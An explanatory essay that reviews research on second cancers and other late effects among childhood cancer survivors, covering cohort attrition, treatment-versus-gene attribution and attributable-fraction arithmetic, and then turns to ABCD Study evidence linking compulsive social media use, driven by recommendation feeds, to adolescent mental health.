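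In 2025 Rusha Bhandari and colleagues published the study's first full account of survivors over 50. The ASCO Post's *Long-Term Risks Revealed for Older Survivors of Childhood Cancers*, which summarised it in 2026, reports that 7,490 survivors had reached that age. About a third of them were expected to die within the next 15 years. The group's death rate was 3.2 times the general population's, and a subsequent cancer was the most common cause of death. By age 65, 79% had a severe, disabling, life-threatening or fatal chronic condition, compared with 42% of siblings. Survivors were no more likely than siblings to report poor mental health.

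Bhandari and colleagues attributed 40% of the cancers that survivors developed after age 50 to radiotherapy, typically received more than four decades earlier. Survivors who had never had radiotherapy developed cancer at about the same rate as other people their age.

Younger survivors in the study died at about six times the normal rate, but by this age the figure had fallen to about three times. Bhandari and colleagues think the drop probably reflects the higher background death rate at older ages, but people who live to 50 after childhood cancer may also have been hardier, or more lightly treated, than those who died earlier.

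### Did using less radiation help?

Doctors began to change treatments while the survivors were still being followed. They hoped to cause fewer later tumours without curing fewer children, as ecancer's *Risk of subsequent malignancies reduced among childhood cancer survivors* describes. The early results justified the change. Of the five-year survivors from the 1970s and 1980s, 18% died within the next 25 years, according to *Reduction in Late Mortality among 5 year Survivors of Childhood Cancer* (2016).

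If radiation causes later cancers and doctors use less of it, children treated more recently should develop fewer of them. Turcotte and colleagues tested this in *Temporal Trends in Treatment and Subsequent Neoplasm Risk Among 5-Year Survivors* (2017), using data on 23,603 people. The proportion who received radiotherapy fell from 77% in the 1970s to 33% in the 1990s. Among those who received it, the median dose fell only slightly, from 30 to 26 Gy.

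In the 2010 analysis, patients diagnosed in the 1980s seemed to do better than those diagnosed in the early 1970s, but they had also been followed for less time, and the researchers could not tell whether that explained the difference. The 2017 paper avoided this problem by comparing everyone at 15 years after diagnosis. At that point, 2.1% of survivors diagnosed in the 1970s had developed a subsequent malignancy, compared with 1.7% from the 1980s and 1.3% from the 1990s. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, that is a drop of about eight people with a new cancer per 1,000 survivors.

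Turcotte and colleagues found that the rate of new malignancies fell by 13% for each five years later that people were diagnosed. Much else changed in medicine between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the fall alone does not show what caused it. They therefore used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the fall could be explained by changes in the treatment each person received. If radiation was responsible, people with similar doses should have similar risks whichever decade they were treated in. The analysis linked the declines in malignancies, meningiomas (usually benign tumours of the lining of the brain) and skin cancers to lower radiation doses.

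This is good evidence that acting on the findings worked. It is stronger than the original association alone because the outcome changed after the exposure did. But it covers only the tumours that appear early. The average child in the cohort was almost eight at diagnosis and so about 23 at the 15-year mark, when few of the breast cancers caused by radiation have appeared. The full effect will become visible when the patients of the 1990s reach their forties and fifties.

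British data are less encouraging. *Long term cause specific mortality among 34 489 five year survivors* found no clear overall decline in excess deaths from subsequent neoplasms among people treated more recently. The excess fell after Wilms tumour, a kidney cancer, but rose after soft tissue sarcoma. The overall trend had a p-value of 0.10, meaning that if there were no real trend, one at least this strong would still appear about one time in ten, so a moderate decline remains possible. Deaths also lag behind diagnoses and depend on both how often second cancers occur and how well doctors treat them.

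### The people the study misses

Almost a third of the eligible survivors in the first round never joined, and participation has fallen further since. *Symptom burden, healthcare utilization, and risky behaviors in survivors* reports that 72% of 17,237 people who completed the first questionnaire also completed a later one, though some of the others had died. In *Development and Validation of Models to Predict Poor Health-Related Quality of Life*, 9,284 survivors had answered the first questionnaire and a second one in the early 2000s, but 3,290 (35%) did not complete the 2014 to 2016 survey. Bhandari and colleagues had questionnaires from only 2,920 of the 7,490 people who reached age 50.

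Losses on this scale could bias the results in either direction, depending on whether people with a new cancer are more or less likely to answer. Turcotte's figures allow a rough check. Of the 4,509 survivors who had reached 40, 1,338 returned no questionnaire after that birthday. Among these, 17% had already had a subsequent neoplasm before 40, compared with 15% of those who did answer. So the people who stopped responding were not noticeably healthier up to that age, but nobody can run the same check on what happened to them later.

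The five-year rule also leaves out patients who did not survive five years. The rule exists because many children die of the original cancer in the first years, and the causes of later illness are hard to disentangle. At Gustave Roussy, none of the excluded patients had developed a second cancer. In Canada, however, *Subsequent Primary Neoplasms and Mortality Among Survivors of Childhood Cancer in Alberta* counted 50 new neoplasms when follow-up included all children, but only 21 among five-year survivors. A study that starts at five years is poor at finding early harms, including many of the leukaemias that follow treatment.

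Self-report is a weakness for conditions other than cancer, because most have no equivalent of a pathology report to confirm them. The people Zuckerman and Srivastava interviewed agreed that medical examinations would be better, but most thought examining the whole cohort would be too expensive. St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis does examine more than 6,000 of its former patients, about 40% of whom also belong to the larger study. Researchers can therefore compare questionnaires with clinical findings for some participants.

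### Cost, and treatments that have changed

Zuckerman and Srivastava put the National Cancer Institute's direct spending at $38.3 million up to 2010, although the two grants they list add up to $39.3 million. Either total averages a little over $2 million a year and comes to roughly $2,000 for each survivor and sibling enrolled by then. These figures exclude projects that used the cohort with outside funding.

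Results came slowly. The first papers appeared in 1999, more than five years after funding began, and 2003 was the first year with more than ten. By 2008, US guidelines for the care of survivors cited about a quarter of the study's papers, though these made up only 4% of the guidelines' references. A few of the people interviewed thought that the cohort had already yielded its most important findings and that the money might do more good elsewhere. The results on survivors over 40 and over 50 came after those interviews, as did the comparison of treatment decades. If funding had stopped in 2010, the funder would never have learned from that comparison whether cutting radiation had worked.

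As with the Hodgkin studies, the findings are about older treatments. City of Hope (2025), the cancer centre where Bhandari works, notes that the results for people over 50 reflect treatments from the 1970s and 1980s. These results are therefore a poor guide to the future of a child who starts treatment now. The oncologist Lisa Diller says in Boston Children's Hospital's *Forecasting the future for childhood cancer survivors* that there is no information yet on long-term survival after newer treatments such as CAR-T therapy, which uses a patient's own modified immune cells. The study's researchers are now assembling a cohort of more recently treated children.

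### Pooling European records

One way to get more cases is to combine cohorts, as de Vathaire did after 1989. *Second malignant neoplasms after a first cancer in childhood* (de Vathaire, Hawkins and colleagues, 1999) covered 4,400 patients from eight French and British centres. Both men also co-wrote *Risk of subsequent gliomas and meningiomas among 69,460 5-year survivors* (Heymer, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024), which came from PanCareSurFup, a project that combines 13 cohorts from 12 European countries. It included 7,064 people who had reached 50, and a quarter of the cohort had been followed past 40.

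Those numbers matter for rare tumours such as gliomas, a group of brain tumours, because a single cohort includes few of them in older survivors. Heymer and colleagues had 279 gliomas, enough to show that leukaemia survivors over 40 still had ten times the normal risk, and that people over 50 who had survived brain or spinal tumours still had four times the normal risk. Melanoma poses the same problem. Before *Risk of subsequent primary melanoma in 68 002 five-year survivors*, another PanCareSurFup paper, the largest detailed study included only ten melanomas in people over 50.

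Many European cohorts also draw on national or regional registries, which list every child with cancer in an area, not just those treated at certain hospitals. This can change the estimated risk. In *Long-term population-based risks of second malignant neoplasms after childhood cancer in Britain*, the excess absolute risk rose only from 11 per 10,000 person-years in the first decade after diagnosis to 15 after 20 years. The Late Effects Study Group, the hospital collaboration behind the early Hodgkin findings, had reported a rise from 15 to 150. The British researchers warn against comparing the two directly because the patients and treatments differed. Specialist hospitals may also see harder cases, and they tend to keep in touch with patients who fall ill. A registry avoids both problems and doesn't rely on survivors to fill in forms.

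Registries hold less information about treatment. The Nordic cohort that Turcotte used for comparison had no treatment data. Heymer and colleagues often knew only whether a patient had received radiotherapy, so they assumed it had gone to the head in everyone treated for leukaemia or a brain tumour, and to other parts of the body in everyone else. Radiotherapy status was unknown for 36 of the 132 gliomas in survivors of brain and spinal tumours.

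The countries also looked for tumours in different ways. Britain supplied 26% of the survivors but 62% of the meningiomas, while Sweden supplied 11% and 3%. Differences in age and treatment may explain part of this gap, but some countries probably missed many of these tumours. Heymer and colleagues did not calculate an SIR for meningiomas, because doctors are likely to find them in survivors, who have more scans, and overlook them in the general population. For gliomas, they could get suitable background rates only from Finland and from England and Wales, so they applied those rates to the other countries, as de Vathaire had done with Denmark's.

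## Separating the effects of treatments, genes and habits

A teenager with Hodgkin lymphoma in the 1980s might have had radiotherapy to the chest, several drugs and an operation to remove her spleen. She might also have inherited genes that made cancer more likely, and started smoking at 20. If she develops a tumour at 40, it counts as one case in the survivors' standardized incidence ratio (SIR), but the ratio doesn't show which of these factors contributed. Combined treatments like hers are common. *Subsequent primary neoplasms after childhood cancer therapy* (Scholz-Kreisel, Becker and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 55% of the patients in a German study had both chemotherapy and radiotherapy, 42% had chemotherapy without radiotherapy, and fewer than 1% had radiotherapy without chemotherapy.

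### Comparing survivors with each other

Survivors differ from the general population in more than their treatment, so researchers also compare survivors with each other. Hawkins, Draper and Kingston (1987) did this in *Incidence of second primary tumours among childhood cancer survivors*, which covered 10,106 people who had lived at least three years after diagnosis. Excluding survivors of retinoblastoma, an eye cancer that can be inherited, those who had received neither radiotherapy nor chemotherapy still had four times the expected number of second tumours. The figure was six times for radiotherapy alone and nine times for both. Had researchers compared survivors only with the general population, they would have attributed the whole ninefold risk to the treatments. Among survivors of inherited retinoblastoma who had received neither treatment, the risk was 13 times the expected level,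 which suggests that the genes themselves raise it.

Turcotte, Liu and colleagues (2019) split 22,154 members of the Childhood Cancer Survivor Study the same four ways in *Chemotherapy and Risk of Subsequent Malignant Neoplasms*.

| Treatment for the first cancer | Survivors | New cancer within 30 years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy only | 7,448 | 3.9% | 3.2–4.5% |
| Chemotherapy and radiotherapy | 10,485 | 9.0% | 8.3–9.7% |
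| Radiotherapy only | 2,063 | 10.8% | 9.2–12.5% |
| Neither | 2,158 | 3.4% | 2.2–4.6% |

The largest difference in cancer rates is between people who had radiotherapy and people who did not. Before adjustment, chemotherapy alone seems to add almost nothing, but the groups also differed in age, sex and type of first cancer. When Turcotte and colleagues adjusted for these, the chemotherapy-only group had about the same cancer rate as the untreated group from 5 to 10 years after diagnosis, and 1.9 times the rate from 10 to 25 years. The confidence interval for the later period starts at 1.0, so chance could explain the difference, though drugs that cause solid tumours would be expected to have a delayed effect.

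The table also doesn't show that chemotherapy protects people who have radiotherapy, even though the figure for the combination (9.0%) is lower than the figure for radiotherapy alone (10.8%). Doctors gave the combination for different cancers and in different decades than radiotherapy alone, and adding drugs often let them use less radiation.

### Regression on recorded doses

Recording only whether a child received each treatment leaves out most of the information in the treatment records. If researchers also use the doses, they can apply regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each exposure while holding the others constant. Suppose some children received a lot of drug A and little of drug B, and others the reverse. Regression finds the effects of A and B that best fit the cancer rates across all the combinations of doses. But if every child who received more of A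 also received more of B, no calculation can separate the effects of the two drugs.

Turcotte and colleagues applied this to the chemotherapy-only group. For every additional 5,000 mg of alkylating agents per square metre of body surface, the rate of new cancers was about 1.2 times as high. Alkylating agents are an older class of drugs that damage DNA. Anthracyclines, another class, had no clear effect on the overall rate of new cancers, but the breast cancer rate was 1.3 times as high for every additional 100 mg/m². As with radiation to the breast, a steady rise with dose is hard to explain by confounding.

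The effect of platinum drugs is harder to separate from that of genes. Survivors who had received more than 750 mg/m² had 2.7 times the cancer rate of those who had received none (confidence interval 1.1 to 6.5). But doctors often use platinum for sarcomas and brain tumours, which are also common in Li-Fraumeni syndrome, an inherited disorder that causes many cancers over a lifetime. Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that platinum treatment may simply be a marker for the syndrome. They had no genetic data, and they could not adjust for the type of first cancer because it largely determined the treatment. Osteosarcoma survivors made up 12% of the chemotherapy-only group and had 28% of its new cancers, but osteosarcoma survivors who had received neither chemotherapy nor radiotherapy also had an SIR of 2.5.

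### Building a case-control study inside a registry

Finding out exactly which treatments tens of thousands of children received is expensive, and most of them never develop a second tumour. Inskip's breast cancer study avoided much of this work by using a nested case-control design, in which researchers collect detailed records only for cohort members who became ill and a few comparable members who did not. The German STATT-SCAR study applies the same design to a national registry that records more than 95% of childhood cancers.

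Among children diagnosed before the age of 15 between 1980 and 2014, Scholz-Kreisel and colleagues identified 1,244 who had developed a subsequent neoplasm at least six months later. For each case, they selected up to four controls of the same sex, diagnosed at a similar age and in a similar year, from a pool of 54,420 patients. Each control had lived without a second tumour for at least as long as the case had.

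If a girl develops thyroid cancer 14 years after leukaemia, her controls must have survived 14 years after their own first cancer without a second tumour. One of them may develop a tumour in year 20 and then enter the study again as a case. In all, 624 people entered the study more than once. Choosing only controls who never developed a second tumour would exaggerate the effect of treatment, because they would tend to have had milder treatment than the cohort as a whole.

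The researchers then add up each person's doses until a cutoff two months to five years before the date of the case's second tumour, because treatment given just before a tumour appears is unlikely to have caused it. They convert doses of nearly 50 drugs to a few common scales, counting a milligram of idarubicin, for instance, as five milligrams of doxorubicin, another anthracycline. Finally, they compare doses within each matched group to estimate an odds ratio for each treatment.

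The matching accounts for age, sex and year of diagnosis, but the results still depend on the quality of the treatment data. The researchers obtained treatment data for the case and at least one control in 83% of the matched groups. About three-quarters of the data describe the treatment planned under a protocol, not the treatment the child received. Doctors sometimes reduced the dose, so the planned figures are somewhat too high. The researchers have both planned and actual doses for some radiotherapy patients, and they intend to use these to estimate and correct the error. The 2023 paper describes the design and contains no risk estimates.

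STATT-SCAR starts counting after six months instead of five years, so it can include early harms. Its 203 cases of acute myeloid leukaemia appeared after an average of 4.4 years, compared with 14.2 years for thyroid cancer and 19.1 for skin tumours. Excluding the first five years would remove more than half of the leukaemias.

### Leukaemia after chemotherapy

Leukaemia that follows chemotherapy has a short latency, which varies with the drug. *Late subsequent leukemia after childhood cancer* (Ghosh, Hyun and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research on these differences. Leukaemia linked to topoisomerase II inhibitors, a class that includes the epipodophyllotoxins, typically appears two to three years after treatment and often involves a rearranged gene called *MLL*. Leukaemia linked to alkylating agents typically appears after four to seven years and involves damage to chromosomes 5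 and 7. These patterns let researchers connect a leukaemia with a type of drug without comparing groups of people.

Because most cases came early, researchers believed that the risk levelled off 10 to 15 years after the first cancer. US guidelines recommend yearly monitoring for up to ten years after these drugs. A 2011 analysis of the Childhood Cancer Survivor Study had already cast some doubt on that belief. It found that the risk was still 3.5 times normal after 15 years, but it had too few cases to examine the role of treatment.

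Ghosh and colleagues had nine more years of follow-up and a larger cohort. Among 25,656 five-year survivors they found 77 leukaemias, counting myelodysplastic syndrome, a related bone marrow disease. Forty-nine appeared between 5 and 15 years after the first diagnosis, for an SIR of 9.3. The other 28 appeared later, one of them almost 43 years after the first cancer, for an SIR of 5.9 (confidence interval 3.9 to 8.4). The total number of leukaemias in any cohort rises as people age, so a rising total alone would be weak evidence of a lasting excess risk. The SIR adjusts for age, and it remained well above normal.

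That is good evidence that the risk persists, but the evidence that chemotherapy causes the very late cases is much weaker. The SIRs for survivors with and without each treatment show why.

| Treatment | 5–15 years: received | 5–15 years: not received | After 15 years: received | After 15 years: not received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epipodophyllotoxins | 25.2 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Alkylating agents | 13.1 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
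| Radiotherapy | 11.8 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

In the earlier period, leukaemia was far more common among people who had received epipodophyllotoxins. After 15 years, none of the treatments made a visible difference. Ghosh and colleagues nonetheless report that survivors who had received more than 4,000 mg/m² of epipodophyllotoxins had five times the risk of very late leukaemia (confidence interval 1.3 to 20.4). Only one of the 28 patients had received that much. That patient counted as about 3.6 people in the analysis, because the study enrolled only some of the eligible survivors of acute lymphoblastic leukaemia and gave those it enrolled extra weight to compensate.

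Alkylating agents look harmful in the 5-to-15-year columns, but many of the children who received them also had other treatments. After adjustment for those treatments, the relative risk at the highest dose was 1.8, with an interval from 0.8 to 4.0, so the increase could be due to chance. This doesn't show that the drugs are safe, since the study left out the first five years.

Something other than the original chemotherapy may explain part of the late excess. Four of the 28 patients with very late leukaemia had already had another new cancer, and treatment for that cancer could have caused the leukaemia. Smoking was more common among them than among other survivors, but the numbers were too small to analyse. Only three of the 77 had a known genetic syndrome, though doctors may not have tested the others.

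Leukaemia remains rare even in this group, with a cumulative incidence of 0.23% from five to 20 years after diagnosis. But it is often fatal, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that doctors consider monitoring the patients at highest risk for longer than ten years.

### Calculating the share due to each cause

The attributable fraction depends on both the relative risk and how common the exposure is. If *p* is the share of the population with the exposure and *RR* is the relative risk, then:

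attributable fraction = *p*(*RR* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*RR* − 1))

The formula follows from setting the risk without the exposure at 1. Everyone has that risk, and the exposed share *p* has an extra *RR* − 1. The top of the formula is the extra risk across the population, and the bottom is the total risk. In the invented town from earlier, one resident in ten had the exposure, which tripled the risk. The extra risk is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and the total is 1.2, so the fraction is one-sixth, as before.

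*Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) shows that Levin's formula can be wrong when there is confounding, even with a correctly adjusted relative risk (*RR*). In the paper's invented example, people with high blood pressure also tend to be inactive, and inactivity causes disease too. Eliminating high blood pressure would prevent 20% of cases, but the formula gives 27% with the unadjusted relative risk and 18% with the adjusted one. An alternative formula multiplies the share of patients who had the exposure, here 60%, by (*RR* − 1)/*RR*. With the adjusted relative risk of 1.5, this gives the correct 20%.

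*Contributions of cancer treatment and genetic predisposition to risk of subsequent neoplasms* (Neupane, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculated attributable fractions for 4,401 survivors in the St. Jude Lifetime Cohort and 7,943 in the Childhood Cancer Survivor Study. It used a regression model that included treatments, genes and habits together. Its main measure of inherited risk was the polygenic risk score, which adds up the small effects of many common genetic variants.

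Treatment and inherited risk together accounted for from 30% of sarcomas to 92% of meningiomas. Radiotherapy was the largest contributor. In the St. Jude cohort, higher radiation doses accounted for 40% of subsequent neoplasms before the age of 35 and 45% from then on. The share due to chemotherapy ranged from 3% for all malignant tumours combined to 35% for sarcomas, and that due to the polygenic score from 1% for meningiomas to 52% for thyroid cancers. Lifestyle contributed little, between 1% and 6% according to St. Jude's announcement, *Genetics and therapy type determine second cancer risk after childhood treatment* (2025). The announcement also gives narrower ranges for chemotherapy (8% to 35%) and the polygenic score (5% to 37%).

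The Childhood Cancer Survivor Study's *Assessing the Contribution of Clinical, Lifestyle, and Genetic factors*, a planning document for the research, breaks down the contributions by tumour type. The estimates are preliminary and come from the St. Jude cohort alone, and the researchers later changed the statistical model. A dash means the contribution was not statistically significant.

| Subsequent neoplasm | Cases | Radiotherapy | Chemotherapy | Rare mutations | Polygenic score |
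|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 605 | 25% | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| Any malignant, excluding non-melanoma skin cancer | 454 | 31% | 6% | 4% | 12% |
| Non-melanoma skin cancer | 249 | 19% | – | 1% | – |
| Breast | 76 | 38% | – | 1% | 48% |
| Thyroid | 86 | 44% | 16% | 8% | 37% |
| Meningioma | 149 | 77% | 11% | – | – |
| Sarcoma | 32 | – | 27% | 23% | 28% |

Lifestyle did not contribute significantly to any of these tumours unless the researchers included diet, which brought lifestyle's share to 10% for malignant tumours and 9% for thyroid cancers. The overall figure for radiotherapy rose from 25% in this draft to at least 40% in the published paper, so the ranking of causes is more reliable than the exact percentages.

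The genetic percentages also depend on whom researchers count as exposed. Neupane and colleagues compared people in the top two-thirds of the polygenic score with people in the bottom third, using cut-offs from the general population, so most people have "elevated" genetic risk. If two-thirds of a cohort have elevated risk and it raises their risk by half, the attributable fraction is 25%. If researchers counted only the top tenth as exposed, the same relative risk would give a fraction of 5%. Doctors can reduce radiation but can't change a patient's genes, so the genetic figure is mainly useful for deciding whom to screen.

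### Why the shares can exceed 100%

The four percentages for thyroid cancer in the table add up to 105%, but the planning document's combined estimate for treatment, genes and lifestyle is 76%. The two figures are consistent because one cancer can have several causes, and removing any one of them might have prevented it.

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses invented rates of head and neck cancer to show that the shares of cases due to different causes can add up to more than 100%. The rate per 100,000 person-years is 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for people who only drink, 4 for people who only smoke and 12 for people who do both. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would be 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. If they had never drunk alcohol, their rate would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The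 total is 142% because many cases needed both causes, and both percentages include them.

For the same reason, nobody can work out the share of cases due to one cause by subtracting the shares due to other causes from 100%. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that up to 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most cases, leaving too few for work to have caused 40%. Rothman and Greenland point out that this argument fails, whether or not the 40% figure was right, because a worker's lung cancer can be due to both asbestos and cigarettes.

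Genes and radiation seem to combine in a similar way. *Polygenic risk scores, radiation treatment exposures and subsequent cancer risk* (Gibson, Karyadi and colleagues, 2024) covers 11,220 survivors from the same two cohorts. The National Cancer Institute's *For childhood cancer survivors, inherited genetic factors influence risk of cancers* (2024) gives the results for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. A high polygenic score multiplied the risk by 2.7, and a higher radiation dose to the skin multiplied it by 12. People with both had 18.3 times the risk of people with neither, compared with about 13.7 times if the two effects simply added up (1 + 1.7 + 11). Gibson and colleagues also found more-than-additive effects for breast and thyroid cancer.

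Healio's *DNA repair-gene variants linked to subsequent neoplasm risk in pediatric cancer survivors* (2020) reports that rare mutations in a set of 60 cancer genes raised the risk of a subsequent neoplasm whatever treatment a survivor had received, but those in DNA repair genes mattered most after high doses of radiotherapy or chemotherapy. This makes biological sense, since these treatments damage DNA.

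When genes and treatment interact, it makes little sense to attribute a cancer to only one of them. Among women who had chest radiotherapy, 33.9% of those with a high polygenic score had developed breast cancer by age 50, compared with 21.4% of those with a low score. A researcher who studied only these women would attribute the difference to genes, because all of them had radiation, while one who compared women with the same score but different doses would attribute any difference in risk to radiation.

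### What the lifestyle result means

The finding that lifestyle contributed little applies to fairly young people. Half of the survivors were younger than 33 in the St. Jude cohort and 36 in the other, and the researchers suggest that habits may not yet have had time to affect cancer risk. A 35-year-old who has smoked since 18 has smoked for 17 years, a short time compared with the latency of many cancers. The study is therefore weak evidence about how habits will affect the same people's cancer risk at 60.

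The researchers also measured habits less precisely than treatment. They planned to use simple categories, such as whether a person smoked, drank heavily or was obese, mostly from a single questionnaire. For people without a new tumour, this would be the first questionnaire completed after age 18, but for people with one, it would be the last completed before the tumour, so the two groups could have answered at different ages. The Childhood Cancer Survivor Study had no information on diet. Part of the contrast between treatment and lifestyle may therefore reflect differences in the quality of the records.

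*Body mass index, physical activity, and subsequent neoplasm risk* (2025), another analysis of the Childhood Cancer Survivor Study, did find that obese survivors had a higher risk of several types of new tumour and physically active survivors had a lower one. The rate of new skin tumours was 28% lower among the more active. These findings are compatible with St. Jude's estimate. If 30% of survivors are obese and obesity raises their risk by a fifth, the attributable fraction is about 6%, the top of St. Jude's range for lifestyle. But the association with physical activity may not be entirely causal, because heart or lung damage from cancer treatment can make exercise difficult, and the treatment may also cause the tumour.

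Using a recommendation feed or a chatbot is also a habit. People who choose to use one may already differ from those who don't, and people often misremember their use. The closest parallel in the survivor research is therefore the work on smoking, weight and exercise, not radiation, and that work has the least certain results.

### What made separation possible, and what remains confounded

Researchers could separate the effects of radiation from those of chemotherapy because hospitals had recorded doses before anyone knew who would develop a second tumour, and the doses varied for reasons that had little to do with later cancer risk. Children with the same disease received different treatment depending on the year and the protocol. STATT-SCAR's database contains 124 protocols, many with several treatment arms. The share of German patients treated under a national protocol rose from about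 60% in the early 1980s to 95% in 2014, which made their treatment easier to reconstruct.

Neither treatment nor illness can change the genes a person inherited, so researchers can measure them decades later, but they still need to test everyone in the same way. The German registry has some information on inherited syndromes, but doctors were more likely to report a syndrome after a second tumour than after the first. Relying on those reports would make the syndromes seem more dangerous than they are. The evidence on polygenic scores comes from a narrower range of people, since Gibson's results come from survivors of European ancestry and 88% of the people in Neupane's study were White.

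The type of first cancer is the hardest factor to separate from treatment, because it determines which drugs a child receives and may share a genetic cause with the second cancer. The effects of drugs that doctors nearly always give together are also hard to separate. More frequent check-ups after heavier treatment could make that treatment look more harmful. Income and neighbourhood could affect both habits and access to care, but Neupane's analysis did not include them. A later proposal in the Childhood Cancer Survivor Study would include both when estimating how much each factor contributes to survivors' deaths.

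## Recommendation feeds and adolescent mental health

Recommendation feeds are among the oldest AI products in mass use. For more than a decade, Instagram, YouTube and similar apps have used machine learning to choose much of what people see. Researchers have followed thousands of children through the years when most of them start using these apps. Many of these studies find that heavy or compulsive users have somewhat worse mental health later, but researchers still disagree about how much of the difference social media causes.

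### How a feed chooses what to show

When someone opens an app, software gathers posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the person is to watch each post to the end, like it, comment on it or share it. The software combines these estimates into a score for each post, shows the highest-scoring posts first, and uses the person's reactions to improve later estimates. A girl who watches two dieting videos to the end will probably get more of them, even if they upset her, because the software mainly has data on what she watched, not on how she felt.

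Ranking is only one of the ways social media might affect her. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) also lists cyberbullying, comparison with other people's idealised lives, and lost sleep. A cruel message from a classmate hurts whether or not a model ranks her feed, while a feed that is hard to put down may make her lose more sleep. Almost everyone on the big apps gets a ranked feed, so researchers can't compare her with similar girls who use the same app without one. They usually measure social media use as a whole, which doesn't separate any effect of the feed from the other effects.

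### The ABCD Study

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study is the largest long-term study of child health and brain development in the United States. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers at 21 sites recruited almost 11,900 children aged 9 and 10. They see the children every year and plan to follow them into adulthood, with brain scans, blood samples and mental health assessments, according to *Addictive Use of Phones, Social Media, & Video Games Is “Common”* (2025), an article from BBRF, an American charity that funds psychiatric research.

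The study began before most of the children used social media much. Average use rose from about 7 minutes a day at the first visit to 73 minutes three years later (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025, *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*). Researchers therefore know what the children were like beforehand, which studies of existing users usually can't establish. Few children have dropped out. Parents rated the depressive symptoms of 11,859 children at the first visit and 10,093 at the fourth, 85% as many.

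The measures of screen use are much weaker. Children estimate how long they spend on social media on a typical weekday and a typical weekend day, and researchers average the two across the week. The children chose from a few categories at the first two visits and gave hours and minutes after that. Separate questionnaires ask about compulsive use, with statements such as "I feel the need to use social media apps more and more". Children who report no gaming, social media or phone use don't receive these questionnaires, which left out 3,122 children at the two-year follow-up, according to *Social epidemiology of early adolescent problematic screen use in the United States*.

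The ABCD researchers also tried recording use directly. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone app that logged the time spent in every other app for three weeks. Of 4,754 participants at the four-year follow-up, 1,483 agreed to install it, but Apple blocked this kind of tracking, so the researchers got data from only 495 Android users. Logged and reported social media time for those weeks correlated at 0.64. In their estimates for the past year, 31% of the children under-reported by at least half an hour a day relative to the logs, and 22% over-reported by at least as much.

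These errors may be related to mood. Children who reported more social media use over the past year had slightly more symptoms such as anxiety and depression, but children whose phones logged more use did not. Perhaps unhappy children overestimate their use. But the association was very weak, and three weeks of logs may not represent a year, so the difference could also be due to chance.

### Compulsive use and later distress

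In *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (*JAMA*, 2025), Yunyu Xiao of Weill Cornell Medicine and colleagues analysed answers to the compulsive-use questionnaires from 4,285 children who had completed surveys two, three and four years after joining the study. They used a statistical model to group children whose scores followed a similar course. For social media, 10% had high scores and 31% had scores that rose over time, according to Psychiatric News' *Screentime Addictive Behaviors in Children Common, Tied to Later Suicidality* (2025). The rest had low scores.

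After adjustment for other factors, children with rising social media scores were 2.14 times as likely as those with low scores to have shown suicidal behaviour by the four-year follow-up (confidence interval 1.61 to 2.85), and children with high scores were 2.39 times as likely (1.66 to 3.43). Suicidal behaviour includes preparations and interrupted attempts as well as actual attempts. Differences in everyday symptoms were smaller. Children with rising scores were about one point higher on a scale of aggression and rule-breaking with a standard deviation of ten.

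If the association between compulsive use and suicidal behaviour were entirely causal, about a third of the suicidal behaviour would be attributable to compulsive use. The extra risk would be 0.31 × 1.14 + 0.10 × 1.39, or 0.49, out of a total of 1.49. If distress causes the compulsive use instead, the attributable share could be zero.

These explanations are hard to tell apart because the study's measurements of exposure and outcome overlap in time. At the four-year follow-up, researchers asked about suicidal behaviour over the previous year, but they had grouped the children partly by addictive-use scores from that same visit. A boy who became depressed at 13 and then began using his phone compulsively could end up in the group with rising scores. Weill Cornell Medicine, in *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time*, acknowledged that the study does not prove that addictive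 use causes mental health problems.

In *Prospective Associations Between Early Adolescent Problematic Screen Use, Mental Health, Sleep*, Nagata, Shim and colleagues (2026) measured problematic use in 8,119 ABCD participants aged 11 and 12 and their health a year later, adjusting for potential confounders measured at the earlier visit. Problematic use of phones or social media predicted more symptoms of depression, attention problems and conduct problems. It also predicted suicidal behaviour, disturbed sleep and starting to use alcohol or other substances. The associations were stronger than those in earlier work on total screen time, according to the publisher's announcement, *Addictive Digital Habits in Early Adolescence Linked to Mental Health Struggles* (2026). Measuring use first makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a child's mood can start to decline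 well before a questionnaire detects it.

### Why time and compulsion give different answers

Xiao and colleagues found no association between total screen time at the first visit and any of their outcomes. This is weaker evidence that screen time is harmless than it may seem, because the children were about ten at that visit and hardly used social media. The researchers measured compulsive use two to four years later, much closer to the outcomes. *Screen time and mental health*, an analysis of 9,538 children in the same cohort, did find small associations between total screen time at the first visit and symptoms over the next two years.

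The two measures also describe different things. Two hours of video calls with cousins add as much to total time as two hours of scrolling that a child tried and failed to stop. But some questions about compulsive use come close to measuring distress itself. For example, a child with few problems is unlikely to agree with the item "I play video games so I can forget about my problems". Items like this make some association with poor mental health almost inevitable.

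Temperament may influence both screen use and mental health. *Prospective Predictors of Adolescent Screen Time and Problematic Screen Use* (Grund and Luciana, 2025) found that ABCD participants who were more prone to act rashly when emotional at age 9 or 10 spent more time on screens at 12 to 15. This is selection into use, and the trait was present before most of the children had social media habits.

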